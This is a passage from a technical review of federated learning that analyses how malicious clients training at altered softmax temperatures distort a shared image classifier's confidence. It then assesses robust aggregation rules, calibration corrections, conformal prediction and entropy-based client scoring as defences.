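The most likely reason is that clients training at an altered temperature send updates similar to those of honest clients. MultiKrum evaluates an update by its distance from the others, while FoolsGold and FLTrust use its direction. If a manipulated update is ordinary in both distance and direction, it stays in the average, and so does its effect on confidence. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument, and their measurements support much of it. Their mathematical analysis supports it less well because it leaves out the part of the update that changes the confidence.

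### How closely manipulated updates resemble honest ones

Lee and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for ten local steps at temperature 1 and at various other temperatures, then compared the resulting updates. The cosine similarity between the manipulated update and the honest one never fell below about 0.93. Two cruder attacks, shifting every label to another class and adding random noise to the update, typically reduced the similarity to about 0.2 or lower.

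A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. A manipulated update of length 1 would then have a component of 0.93 along the honest update and one of 0.37 at right angles to it. That deviation is sizeable, but updates from honest clients with different data may differ more. If their updates have a cosine of 0.4, for example, changing the temperature alters an update much less than changing the client does.

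The result depends on the malicious clients also adjusting their learning rate, as they did in the main experiments. Without this adjustment, their updates drifted away from the honest direction as they took more local steps.

Cosine similarity measures how much an attack changed the update's direction, not how much harm it does. Random noise easily lowers the similarity in a large model. In a model with a million parameters, noise of 0.01 in each parameter has a total length of about 10. If the honest update has length 2, the similarity falls to about 0.2. Yet noise of this size hardly affected accuracy in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. Temperature manipulation, by contrast, changes the direction only slightly but has a large effect on confidence.

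They also compared the trained models' internal representations, using centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the cosine similarity between two networks' logits. CKA compares the features that two networks compute just before the output layer, by checking whether both networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. To see how much honest models vary, they trained the network five times with different random seeds. Between these models, both measures typically stayed above about 0.8. The models trained at altered temperatures stayed within roughly the same range, with a logit similarity of at least 0.85 and a CKA above about 0.8. Their accuracy was between 61.1% and 66.8%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Models trained on shifted labels had a high CKA but a very low logit similarity, because they had learned useful features but attached the wrong classes to them.

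This second set of results is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity and CKA both ignore overall scale. If an attack doubles the logits 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, the confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87, but the cosine similarity to the original logits is 1. The comparison therefore shows that the attacked models sort images into classes much as honest ones do, which their accuracy already suggested. The honest range is also generous, because it comes from models trained separately from different seeds. Those models differ a great deal, whereas clients in a federation all start each round from the same parameters.

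### How each rule treats such an update

A simplified calculation shows what a similarity of 0.93 means for each rule. Suppose that:

- every update has length 1;
- any two honest clients' updates have a similarity of 0.4, and the server's update under FLTrust has the same similarity to each of them;
- an attack adds a deviation at right angles to all the honest updates, and two attackers who use the same attack add exactly the same deviation.

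The FoolsGold rows in the table assume three honest clients and two attackers. The FLTrust row assumes four honest clients and one attacker.

| | Honest | Altered temperature | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the client's own honest update | 1 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| MultiKrum: distance from another honest client | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| FoolsGold: highest similarity to another client | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
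| FoolsGold: final weight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FLTrust: share of the weight | 20% | 19% | 5% |

Under MultiKrum, the manipulated update is only 2% further from the honest ones than they are from one another. Real clients' distances vary by more than that, so the score can't reliably single it out. But MultiKrum also depends on the updates' lengths, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. If the manipulated update were 1.4 times as long as the honest ones, its distance from them would be 1.39, which is more than for wrong labels. The published similarities therefore only partly support the explanation for MultiKrum.

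FoolsGold can hardly tell the attackers from honest clients by similarity, because the attackers share a temperature setting but not a dataset. Two sybils with 1s labelled as 7s push the model towards the same mistake, whereas two clients that train at a temperature of 5 on their own correctly labelled photographs mostly learn what those photographs contain, as honest clients do. Even if the attackers' deviations were identical, their similarity would be only 0.48, against 0.40 for two honest clients, and the last steps of FoolsGold would give all five clients full weight. If the deviations were unrelated, the attackers' similarity would be 0.35, below the honest clients' 0.40.

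The 0.93 describes the whole update, but FoolsGold compares only output-layer parameters. These control the logits directly, so the temperature may have a stronger effect there. Fung and colleagues chose this layer because the size of its parameters determines their influence on the predicted probabilities. The layer is therefore a sensible place to check for a change in confidence, but FoolsGold checks it for similarity between clients, and honest clients with similar data also resemble each other there.

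FLTrust gives a manipulated update slightly less trust than an honest one. In the default federation of Lee and colleagues, 26% of the clients are malicious. If each of them gets 93% of an honest client's trust score, their combined share of the weight falls to 24.6%. In the example of blurred dog and cat photographs, where the right confidence is 80%, malicious clients with 26% of the weight who train at temperature 5 raise the shared model's confidence to 87.2%. With 24.6% of the weight, they raise it to 86.8%. FLTrust would remove less than half a point of a seven-point error.

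Rescaling doesn't help either, because it changes only an update's length, not the ratio of the harmful part to the useful part. The server's own update, which comes from training at temperature 1 on clean data, would pull the confidence back towards the right value, but FLTrust leaves it out of the average.

### What the guarantees cover

In most classifiers, scaling all the output layer's weights and biases by the same positive factor changes the model's confidence but not its predictions. The output layer multiplies the network's features by the weights and adds the biases to produce the logits, so scaling these parameters up by 10% increases the size of every logit by 10% and makes the model more confident. This moves the output-layer parameter vector by a tenth of its length, in the direction it already points. Ten steps of that size double the original logits.

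MultiKrum's guarantee limits how far the result can be from the honest mean, but the limit is the same in every direction. The rule uses only the distances between updates, which don't change when all the updates are rotated together. Any example of an error along one direction can therefore be rotated into an example of an equally large error along the direction that changes confidence.

In the five-client example behind the lower bound of Bareilles and colleagues, each client's number can represent how much it would raise the model's confidence. The honest clients would then lower confidence by 0.25 on average, but MultiKrum would raise it by almost 0.25. The guarantee still holds, and every prediction could stay the same.

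Other rules can't avoid errors of this kind entirely. If four of five clients leave the confidence unchanged and the fifth raises it by 1, the fifth may be an attacker, and the correct result is then 0. The fifth may also be an honest client whose data justify more confidence, with an attacker among the other four, and the honest mean is then 0.25. A rule with a finite robustness coefficient must return 0 because the four matching clients could be the honest ones, so its error in the second case is 0.25. This reasoning underlies the lower limit of $f/(n-2f)$ that Bareilles and colleagues give for every robust rule.

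The other two rules have no guarantee about confidence either. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold against an attacker who wants the model to mistake one class for another while leaving the other classes' probabilities alone. That definition doesn't cover an attacker who shifts the probabilities of all classes and wants no mistakes.

The theorem by Cao and colleagues limits the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible one, but the published proof doesn't establish that this distance shrinks. A small enough distance would protect confidence, since two models with the same parameters have the same confidence. In a single round, FLTrust ensures only that the average update points less than 90 degrees away from the server's update. The average can therefore still have a component at right angles to the server's update, and that component can change the model's confidence.

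### The term that the convergence analysis drops

Lee and colleagues explain the resemblance between updates with the approximation behind their convergence theorem, which equates a malicious client's gradient with an honest one once the learning rate is adjusted. The exact calculation is short. For the logit of class $c$, the gradient after this adjustment is

$$p_c^{(T)} - y_c = (p_c - y_c) + \big(p_c^{(T)} - p_c\big)$$

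The first term on the right is the honest gradient, and the second is the remainder that the approximation drops. The whole effect of the attack comes from this remainder, which is zero only if $T = 1$ or all the logits are equal.

The remainder doesn't contain the label $y_c$, which helps explain why the attack has little effect on accuracy. At a temperature above 1, the altered softmax gives the model's top class a lower probability than the ordinary softmax does, so the remainder pushes that class's logit up, whether or not the class is correct. At a temperature below 1, it pushes the logit down. In both cases, the first term still trains the client's model to predict the correct class, while the remainder changes the model's confidence.

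The accuracy of the approximation depends on what the model has already learned. The table shows the push a single example gives to the gap between the right and wrong classes in a two-class model.

| Current gap | Ordinary training | $T = 0.2$ | $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong prediction) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 (right) | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 (right, very confident) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

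The approximation is exact when the model is undecided. But when the model gets an example right with a gap of 2, the push at $T = 5$ is more than three times the ordinary push, so the dropped remainder is larger than the term the analysis keeps.

Lee and colleagues base the approximation on a curvature lemma, in which the upper bound on how fast the gradient can change falls roughly with $T^2$. But this bound doesn't determine the gradient itself. The remainder follows in one line from the exact formula in their appendix.

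The same problem affects their convergence theorem. If all clients have the same data and compute their gradients without random noise, the theorem implies that the gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks towards zero. For the blurred photographs, this gradient is zero only at a confidence of 80%, so the attack would have no lasting effect. But when a quarter of the clients train at $T = 5$, the confidence settles at 87%, where the ordinary gradient is still 0.07. The theorem therefore can't hold exactly for a federation under this attack. A correct version would need an extra term for the remaining gradient that doesn't vanish with more rounds.

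An earlier paper by the same lead author, a 2024 study of low training temperatures as a way to speed up honest training, comes closer to the exact formula. In it, Lee and colleagues stress that temperature and learning rate aren't interchangeable, because the learning rate changes only the size of a step, while temperature also changes its direction and how much each example counts. Even so, temperature enters the paper's convergence bound only as a divisor of the learning rate.

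The resemblance between updates is an experimental finding, and theory does not guarantee how close it will be in another model or later in training. This does not cast doubt on the measured similarities or shift in confidence.

### A signal among many parameters

The exact gradients also show a difference between honest and malicious clients that a rule could in principle use. When training on the blurred photographs converges, the average gradient is +0.07 for honest clients and −0.21 for malicious ones, so the two groups push the model in opposite directions. If the gap between the two logits were the model's only parameter, FLTrust would give every attacker a trust score of 0, because their updates would directly oppose the server's.

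A real model has many other parameters, and the clients may agree about most of them. Suppose the rest of each update has length 1 and a similarity of 0.4 between clients. Adding the opposed parts of 0.07 and 0.21 lowers the similarity between an honest client and a malicious one from 0.40 to 0.38, so the disagreement barely affects a measure that sums over all parameters. This is an inference from a simple example, because nobody has published the corresponding figures for a real network.

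FoolsGold compares clients' update histories, which might make the disagreement over confidence easier to detect. The malicious clients push confidence the same way in every round, while the random part of their updates partly cancels out, so their histories could become more alike over time. But the honest clients also push back in the same direction every round. FoolsGold would penalise whichever group was more alike overall, and that may not be the attackers.

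The similarity may also not stay at 0.93 throughout training. Lee and colleagues measured it over ten local steps on one dataset, and their description of the test doesn't specify how far the starting model had been trained. The exact formula suggests that this prior training matters. The table compares a manipulated update with the honest one at three stages, using ten hypothetical training examples that each affect their own separate parameters and have a gap of 0, 2 or −2.

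| Stage of training | Similarity, $T = 0.2$ | Similarity, $T = 5$ | Relative length, $T = 0.2$ | Relative length, $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten undecided | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seven right, three wrong | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Nine right, one wrong | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.41 |

At the start the updates are identical. Later, the honest client's update comes mostly from examples it gets wrong, while the update from the client at $T = 5$ still draws on examples it already gets right, so the two updates point in increasingly different directions. Real examples share parameters, which probably keeps the similarity higher than in this table. The measured minimum of 0.93 would also be consistent with a model early in its training. If similarity does fall as training continues, the rules would be most likely to stop the attack in the later rounds, when the updates differ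 most. Measuring the similarity in every round of a full run would show whether it falls.

Whatever its cause, the resemblance can't explain all the results of testing the three rules. FoolsGold and MultiKrum lost almost 20 points of accuracy, which means they treated many clients' updates as suspect or redundant. They evidently removed a lot from the average, but most of it was something other than the malicious clients' influence on confidence.

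### Why FLTrust seems to help more against overconfidence

With FLTrust, the model was less overconfident than with FedAvg when the malicious clients trained at high temperatures, but it remained strongly underconfident when they trained at low ones. Lee and colleagues report this difference but don't explain it, nor does any other source. Two explanations seem possible, and both are inferences.

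One reason is that FLTrust's rescaling can't restore a push that is missing from a client's update, though it can shrink one that is too strong. A client at $T = 5$ pushes too hard on examples that the model already gets right, and if this makes its update longer than the server's, rescaling shortens it. A client at $T = 0.2$ hardly pushes on those examples at all, and multiplying a push near zero by any ordinary factor leaves it near zero. Cao and colleagues lengthen short updates on the theory that they tend to come from honest clients, but a client's update can also be short because a low temperature has stopped most of its learning.

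The example with ten training examples allows a rough check if we assume that the server's update equals the honest one and measure a client's influence by its trust score multiplied by the length of its rescaled update. With nine examples right and one wrong, FLTrust reduces a client's influence by 47% at $T = 5$ but only 12% at $T = 0.2$, compared with plain averaging. This matches the reported pattern. With seven right and three wrong, the reductions are almost equal, at 13% and 12%. Without a defence, the CIFAR-10 model classified about 68% of test images correctly, which is much closer to the second case. The explanation may work for a well-trained model, but it probably doesn't account for this experiment.

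The other possible explanation is that FLTrust lowers the model's confidence even without an attack. Its results at temperature 1 would confirm or rule this out. This could happen, for instance, if the server's updates were shorter than the clients', because rescaling would then slow training and leave the model less confident. This explanation needs fewer assumptions about how individual examples affect the update.

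## Can the server detect or repair the shift in other ways?

The server could correct the model's confidence after training, or measure confidence directly during training and look for the clients that distort it. In the one published test against temperature manipulation, no correction worked reliably. Several detection methods look promising in theory, but nobody seems to have tested them against this attack.

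### Correcting the finished model

Lee and colleagues tested four standard corrections. Each uses labelled examples that the model has not seen:

- Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number.
- Platt scaling turns a score $s$, such as the gap between the top two logits, into the probability $\sigma(as+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two fitted numbers.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase function that never goes down, so a higher score never gets a lower probability.
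- Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins and replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its bin.

They fitted each method on 10, 50, 100, 250 and 500 examples. Temperature scaling helped most but did not consistently return calibration to the level of an unattacked model. The other three methods improved little with more examples and sometimes pushed the signed ECE further from zero.

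Failure with 10 examples is expected. If a model is right 68% of the time, its accuracy on 10 random examples has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is larger than the shift the attack caused on CIFAR-10. With 500 examples, the standard deviation is about 2 points.

The poor results with 500 examples are harder to explain. Histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with the bin's accuracy, so the signed ECE is exactly zero on the calibration examples. The same is true of isotonic regression and Platt scaling if the server fits them to whether each prediction was correct. All three should therefore stay within a few points of zero on new examples of the same kind. Yet temperature scaling did best, even though it doesn't guarantee a signed ECE of zero on the calibration examples.

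The calibration examples may have had a different class mix from the test data, or Lee and colleagues may have fitted a separate correction for each class and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, which would destroy the property. They describe neither choice, so their test is weak evidence that these three methods can't repair the shift.

### When one temperature is enough

If every client trained at temperature $T$, the logits would be roughly $T$ times too large, and dividing them by $T$ would correct them. When only some clients train this way, the distortion varies from input to input.

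This example uses the blurred dog and cat photographs again, with a quarter of the clients malicious and the server aggregating with FedAvg. The photographs now fall into three groups, in which 60%, 80% and 95% show dogs. The table shows the fully trained model's confidence in each group and the temperature that would correct it.

| Right confidence | Confidence, attackers at $T = 5$ | Correcting temperature | Confidence, attackers at $T = 0.2$ | Correcting temperature |
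|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.5% | 1.26 | 55.3% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 86.9% | 1.36 | 73.5% | 0.74 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 2.38 | 93.3% | 0.90 |

No single temperature fits all three groups. If the groups are equally large and the attackers train at $T = 5$, the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood is about 1.96. It changes the three confidences to 56.5%, 72.4% and 97.3%. With each group as its own bin, the ECE falls only from 4.8 to 4.5 points. The signed ECE goes from −4.8 to +2.9, so the model is now underconfident on average, although it is still overconfident about the clearest photographs.

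Isotonic regression could correct all three groups because the attack has kept them in the right order. But it fits a step function and needs enough examples to estimate each step, whereas temperature scaling estimates only one number.

### Letting the clients fit the correction

A server without representative data could ask the clients to fit the correction on their own data. In FedCal (Peng et al., 2024), each client trains a small neural network that adjusts the model's logits without changing their order. The clients line up the neurons in these networks so that matching neurons are combined when the server averages the networks.

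Peng and colleagues tested FedCal with 20 clients and no attackers. The table shows the ECE on CIFAR-100 for two Dirichlet concentrations; the data are more skewed at 0.1.

| Correction | Concentration 1 | Concentration 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Average of the clients' own temperatures | 20.3% | 30.3% |
| FedCal | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Temperature scaling on representative data | 4.1% | 4.8% |

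FedCal does much better than averaging temperatures, but a server with representative labelled data can do better still by fitting one temperature itself. This also keeps malicious clients out of the correction.

Federated Platt scaling is simpler. In *A Federated Approach to Enhance Calibration of Distributed ML-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Talpini, Civiero and colleagues, 2025), clients fit $a$ and $b$ for each class, and the server combines the values with FedAvg. With ten clients and network traffic data, this worked nearly as well as calibration on pooled data and better than calibration by each client alone. It worked poorly for rare kinds of network attack.

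The extended version, *A Federated Calibration Framework for ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), found that 50 examples per class worked about as well as 1,000, except for the rare classes. With ten classes, that is about 500 examples, which is the most that Lee and colleagues tested. Platt scaling can therefore work with that much data, although this result comes from a different kind of model and a setting without an attack.

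Both FedCal and federated Platt scaling rely on honest clients, because their averaging steps have the same weakness as FedAvg. Suppose the server averages temperatures from ten clients. If nine report 1.5 and the tenth reports 51.5, the average is 6.5 and the model becomes severely underconfident, although its accuracy stays the same. A calibration step without a defence can therefore give attackers a more direct way to change confidence than altered training does.

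*Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* proposes federated versions of binning and scaling. Binning worked better when clients' data differed strongly, and scaling worked better under differential privacy. Differential privacy limits each client's contribution and adds noise so that the result reveals little about any one client. Limiting contributions should also reduce a malicious client's influence, but the limit is set for privacy and may not be tight enough to stop an attacker.

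### Conformal prediction with malicious clients

Conformal prediction does not need correct probabilities. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The method takes the probabilities that the model gave to the true class on calibration examples and finds the level that 90% of them reach. If that level is 0.2, the set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two.

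This works for any model, including one with distorted confidence, as long as the calibration examples resemble the new inputs. If an attack during training inflates the probabilities, the level changes with them. The sets may become larger, but they still contain the right answer 90% of the time. A clinic could then send a case to a doctor whenever the set contains more than one diagnosis, instead of using a fixed confidence threshold.

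In federated conformal prediction, the clients supply the calibration data, so malicious clients can corrupt the level. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defends this step with a method much like MultiKrum. Each client sends a histogram of how badly the model's probabilities fit that client's examples. The server computes each histogram's average distance to its nearest neighbours and drops the histograms with the largest averages. It can estimate the number of malicious clients from the histograms, so it doesn't have to know that number in advance.

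The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious and a target of 90%. The average number of classes per set is in brackets.

| Malicious clients report | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that make the sets too small | 82.9% (1.8) | 89.7% (2.3) |
| Scores that make the sets too large | 100% (10) | 89.2% (2.4) |
| Scores with random noise | 97.0% (3.9) | 92.1% (2.6) |

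Without a defence, the second attack made every set contain all ten classes, which is always correct and completely useless.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It requires an honest majority, and it subtracts several terms from the target, including

$$\frac{N_m\,\sigma}{n_b\,(1-\tau)}$$

Here $N_m$ is the total number of calibration examples the malicious clients hold, $n_b$ is the smallest number any honest client holds, and $\tau$ is the ratio of malicious to honest clients. The quantity $\sigma$ measures how much honest clients' score distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 2. With 13 malicious clients among 50 and equal amounts of data, the term is about $20\sigma$, so a difference of 0.045 would reduce the guaranteed frequency from 90% to zero. Giving every client more data wouldn't help, because $N_m$ and $n_b$ would grow together. In the CIFAR-10 experiments,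 under the attack that makes the sets too small, the sets still contained the right answer 89% to 91% of the time for concentrations from 0.1 to 0.9.

The defence of Kang and colleagues starts from an already trained model. That suits temperature manipulation, since conformal prediction can tolerate a model with distorted confidence, but they didn't test the defence against this attack. A September 2026 paper, *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction*, describes existing federated conformal methods as either assuming honest clients or defending only the calibration step. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) aims to reduce the data that clients and server exchange.

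### Monitoring calibration during training

A server that tracks only accuracy would miss the attack. Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy and signed ECE over training rounds on CIFAR-10. The accuracy curves for different training temperatures almost completely overlap, while the signed ECE curves separate in the expected directions.

Measuring the signed ECE requires labelled data that represent the model's inputs in use, and Lee and colleagues point out that such data are rarely available after deployment. Small samples are also noisy. With 100 examples and an accuracy of 68%, chance alone can move the signed ECE by almost 5 points, about as much as the attack did on CIFAR-10 when the malicious clients trained at temperature 2. At temperature 5, the attack's shift was more than twice as large and would be easier to detect.

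Unlabelled data could help the server spot a sudden change. Since the attack barely changes accuracy, most of the shift appears in mean confidence, which the server can measure without labels. However, confidence also rises in honest training as the model improves, and the server needs labels to tell whether the rise is justified.

An alarm threshold is also hard to choose. The honestly trained CIFAR-100 model was so overconfident that it would have triggered almost any alarm, whereas the attack at temperature 2 left the MNIST model better calibrated than honest training did. The server would therefore need to know what honest training produces on the same task. Even then, the shared model's signed ECE wouldn't identify the clients responsible.

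### Scoring clients by confidence or entropy

Some defences examine each client's confidence. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) assumes that any attack makes a client's model less certain. Each client reports a confidence score, and the server uses these scores to split the clients into two groups. It drops the less confident group and gives more weight to the more confident clients in the other.

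This worked well against the attacks tested, which included shuffled labels and small shifts within the honest spread. On CIFAR-10, when half of the 50 clients were malicious, the method's accuracy was 64% to 65% under all four attacks, compared with 13% to 63% for FedAvg. When three quarters were malicious, the method's accuracy was still 56% to 58%.

The defence's evaluation did not cover temperature manipulation, and the defence could make overconfidence worse. It scores a client by the loss on the client's own training data, not by softmax probability, and a lower loss gives a higher score. A client that trains at $T = 5$ widens the logit gap on examples the model already gets right. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 cuts the loss on such an example from 0.13 to 0.02, so the client may get a higher score and more weight. The defence is better suited to low training temperatures, which leave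 the client's model less confident.

The clients also compute the scores themselves, so the server has to trust the scores it receives. Because the server always splits the clients into two groups, it drops some of them even when all are honest.

*SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems. The server itself tests every client's model on generated images and computes the average entropy of the predicted probabilities. The more confident the model is, the lower this entropy. The server keeps only the clients whose average entropy falls between the 30th and 70th percentiles, so it can reject a client for being too confident or too unsure. For CIFAR-10, it uses 14,523 generated images in exaggerated artistic styles meant to make malicious models stand out.

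This seems the most promising published approach against temperature manipulation. Training at a high temperature should give a client's model lower entropy than an honest client's, and training at a low temperature should give it higher entropy. Entropy measures confidence directly, whereas cosine similarity is also affected by everything else in the update. But Alharbi and colleagues tested only backdoors and attacks on accuracy. Whether the method would work here depends on how much entropy varies among honest clients and how much a changed temperature shifts it, and nobody has compared the two.

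They report that with 40% of clients malicious, the rule rejected every malicious client and 17% to 20% of the honest ones. These figures don't fit the rule as they describe it. With 30 clients, a band from the 30th to the 70th percentile keeps 12 and rejects 18. If the 18 rejected include all 12 malicious clients, the other 6 are honest, which is 33% of the 18 honest clients. The rule may therefore reject more honest clients than reported.

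The rule would also waste work in small rounds. With five clients per round, as in the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, it would normally keep only the client with the median entropy and, like Krum, discard the other four clients' work. It could still choose a malicious client in the roughly 10% of rounds where most clients are malicious.

### Using FLTrust's root dataset to check confidence

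A server that runs FLTrust already has clean labelled data, which it could use to measure how each update changes the model's confidence. No published work seems to have tested this.

The closest existing rule, by Molodtsov and colleagues, gives a client more weight the more its update lowers the loss on the server's data. The usual loss rises with both overconfidence and underconfidence, but not equally. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.89 to 1.12 when malicious clients trained at temperature 5, but only to 0.93 when they trained at 0.2. Weighting by loss would therefore probably work better against overconfidence than against underconfidence.

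To catch both, the server could apply each update separately to the current model and measure the change in signed ECE on clean examples. In the example of the blurred photographs, honest and malicious clients push the fully trained model's confidence in opposite directions, so their updates would change the signed ECE in opposite directions even if they were alike in almost every other way. Using the same examples for every update would also make the comparison less noisy.

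Non-IID data would make the results harder to interpret. An honest client with mostly cat photographs may make the model more likely to call dogs cats, and more confident when it does. On the server's data, this looks like an attack. A root dataset with the wrong mix of classes would add to the problem, as it does for FLTrust's trust scores.

The server would also need to keep some of its examples out of its own training. Otherwise its update would raise confidence on the examples it uses for checking, and honest clients would look underconfident by comparison. Splitting 100 root examples in half would leave only 50 for the check, few enough that chance can move the signed ECE by about 6 or 7 points.
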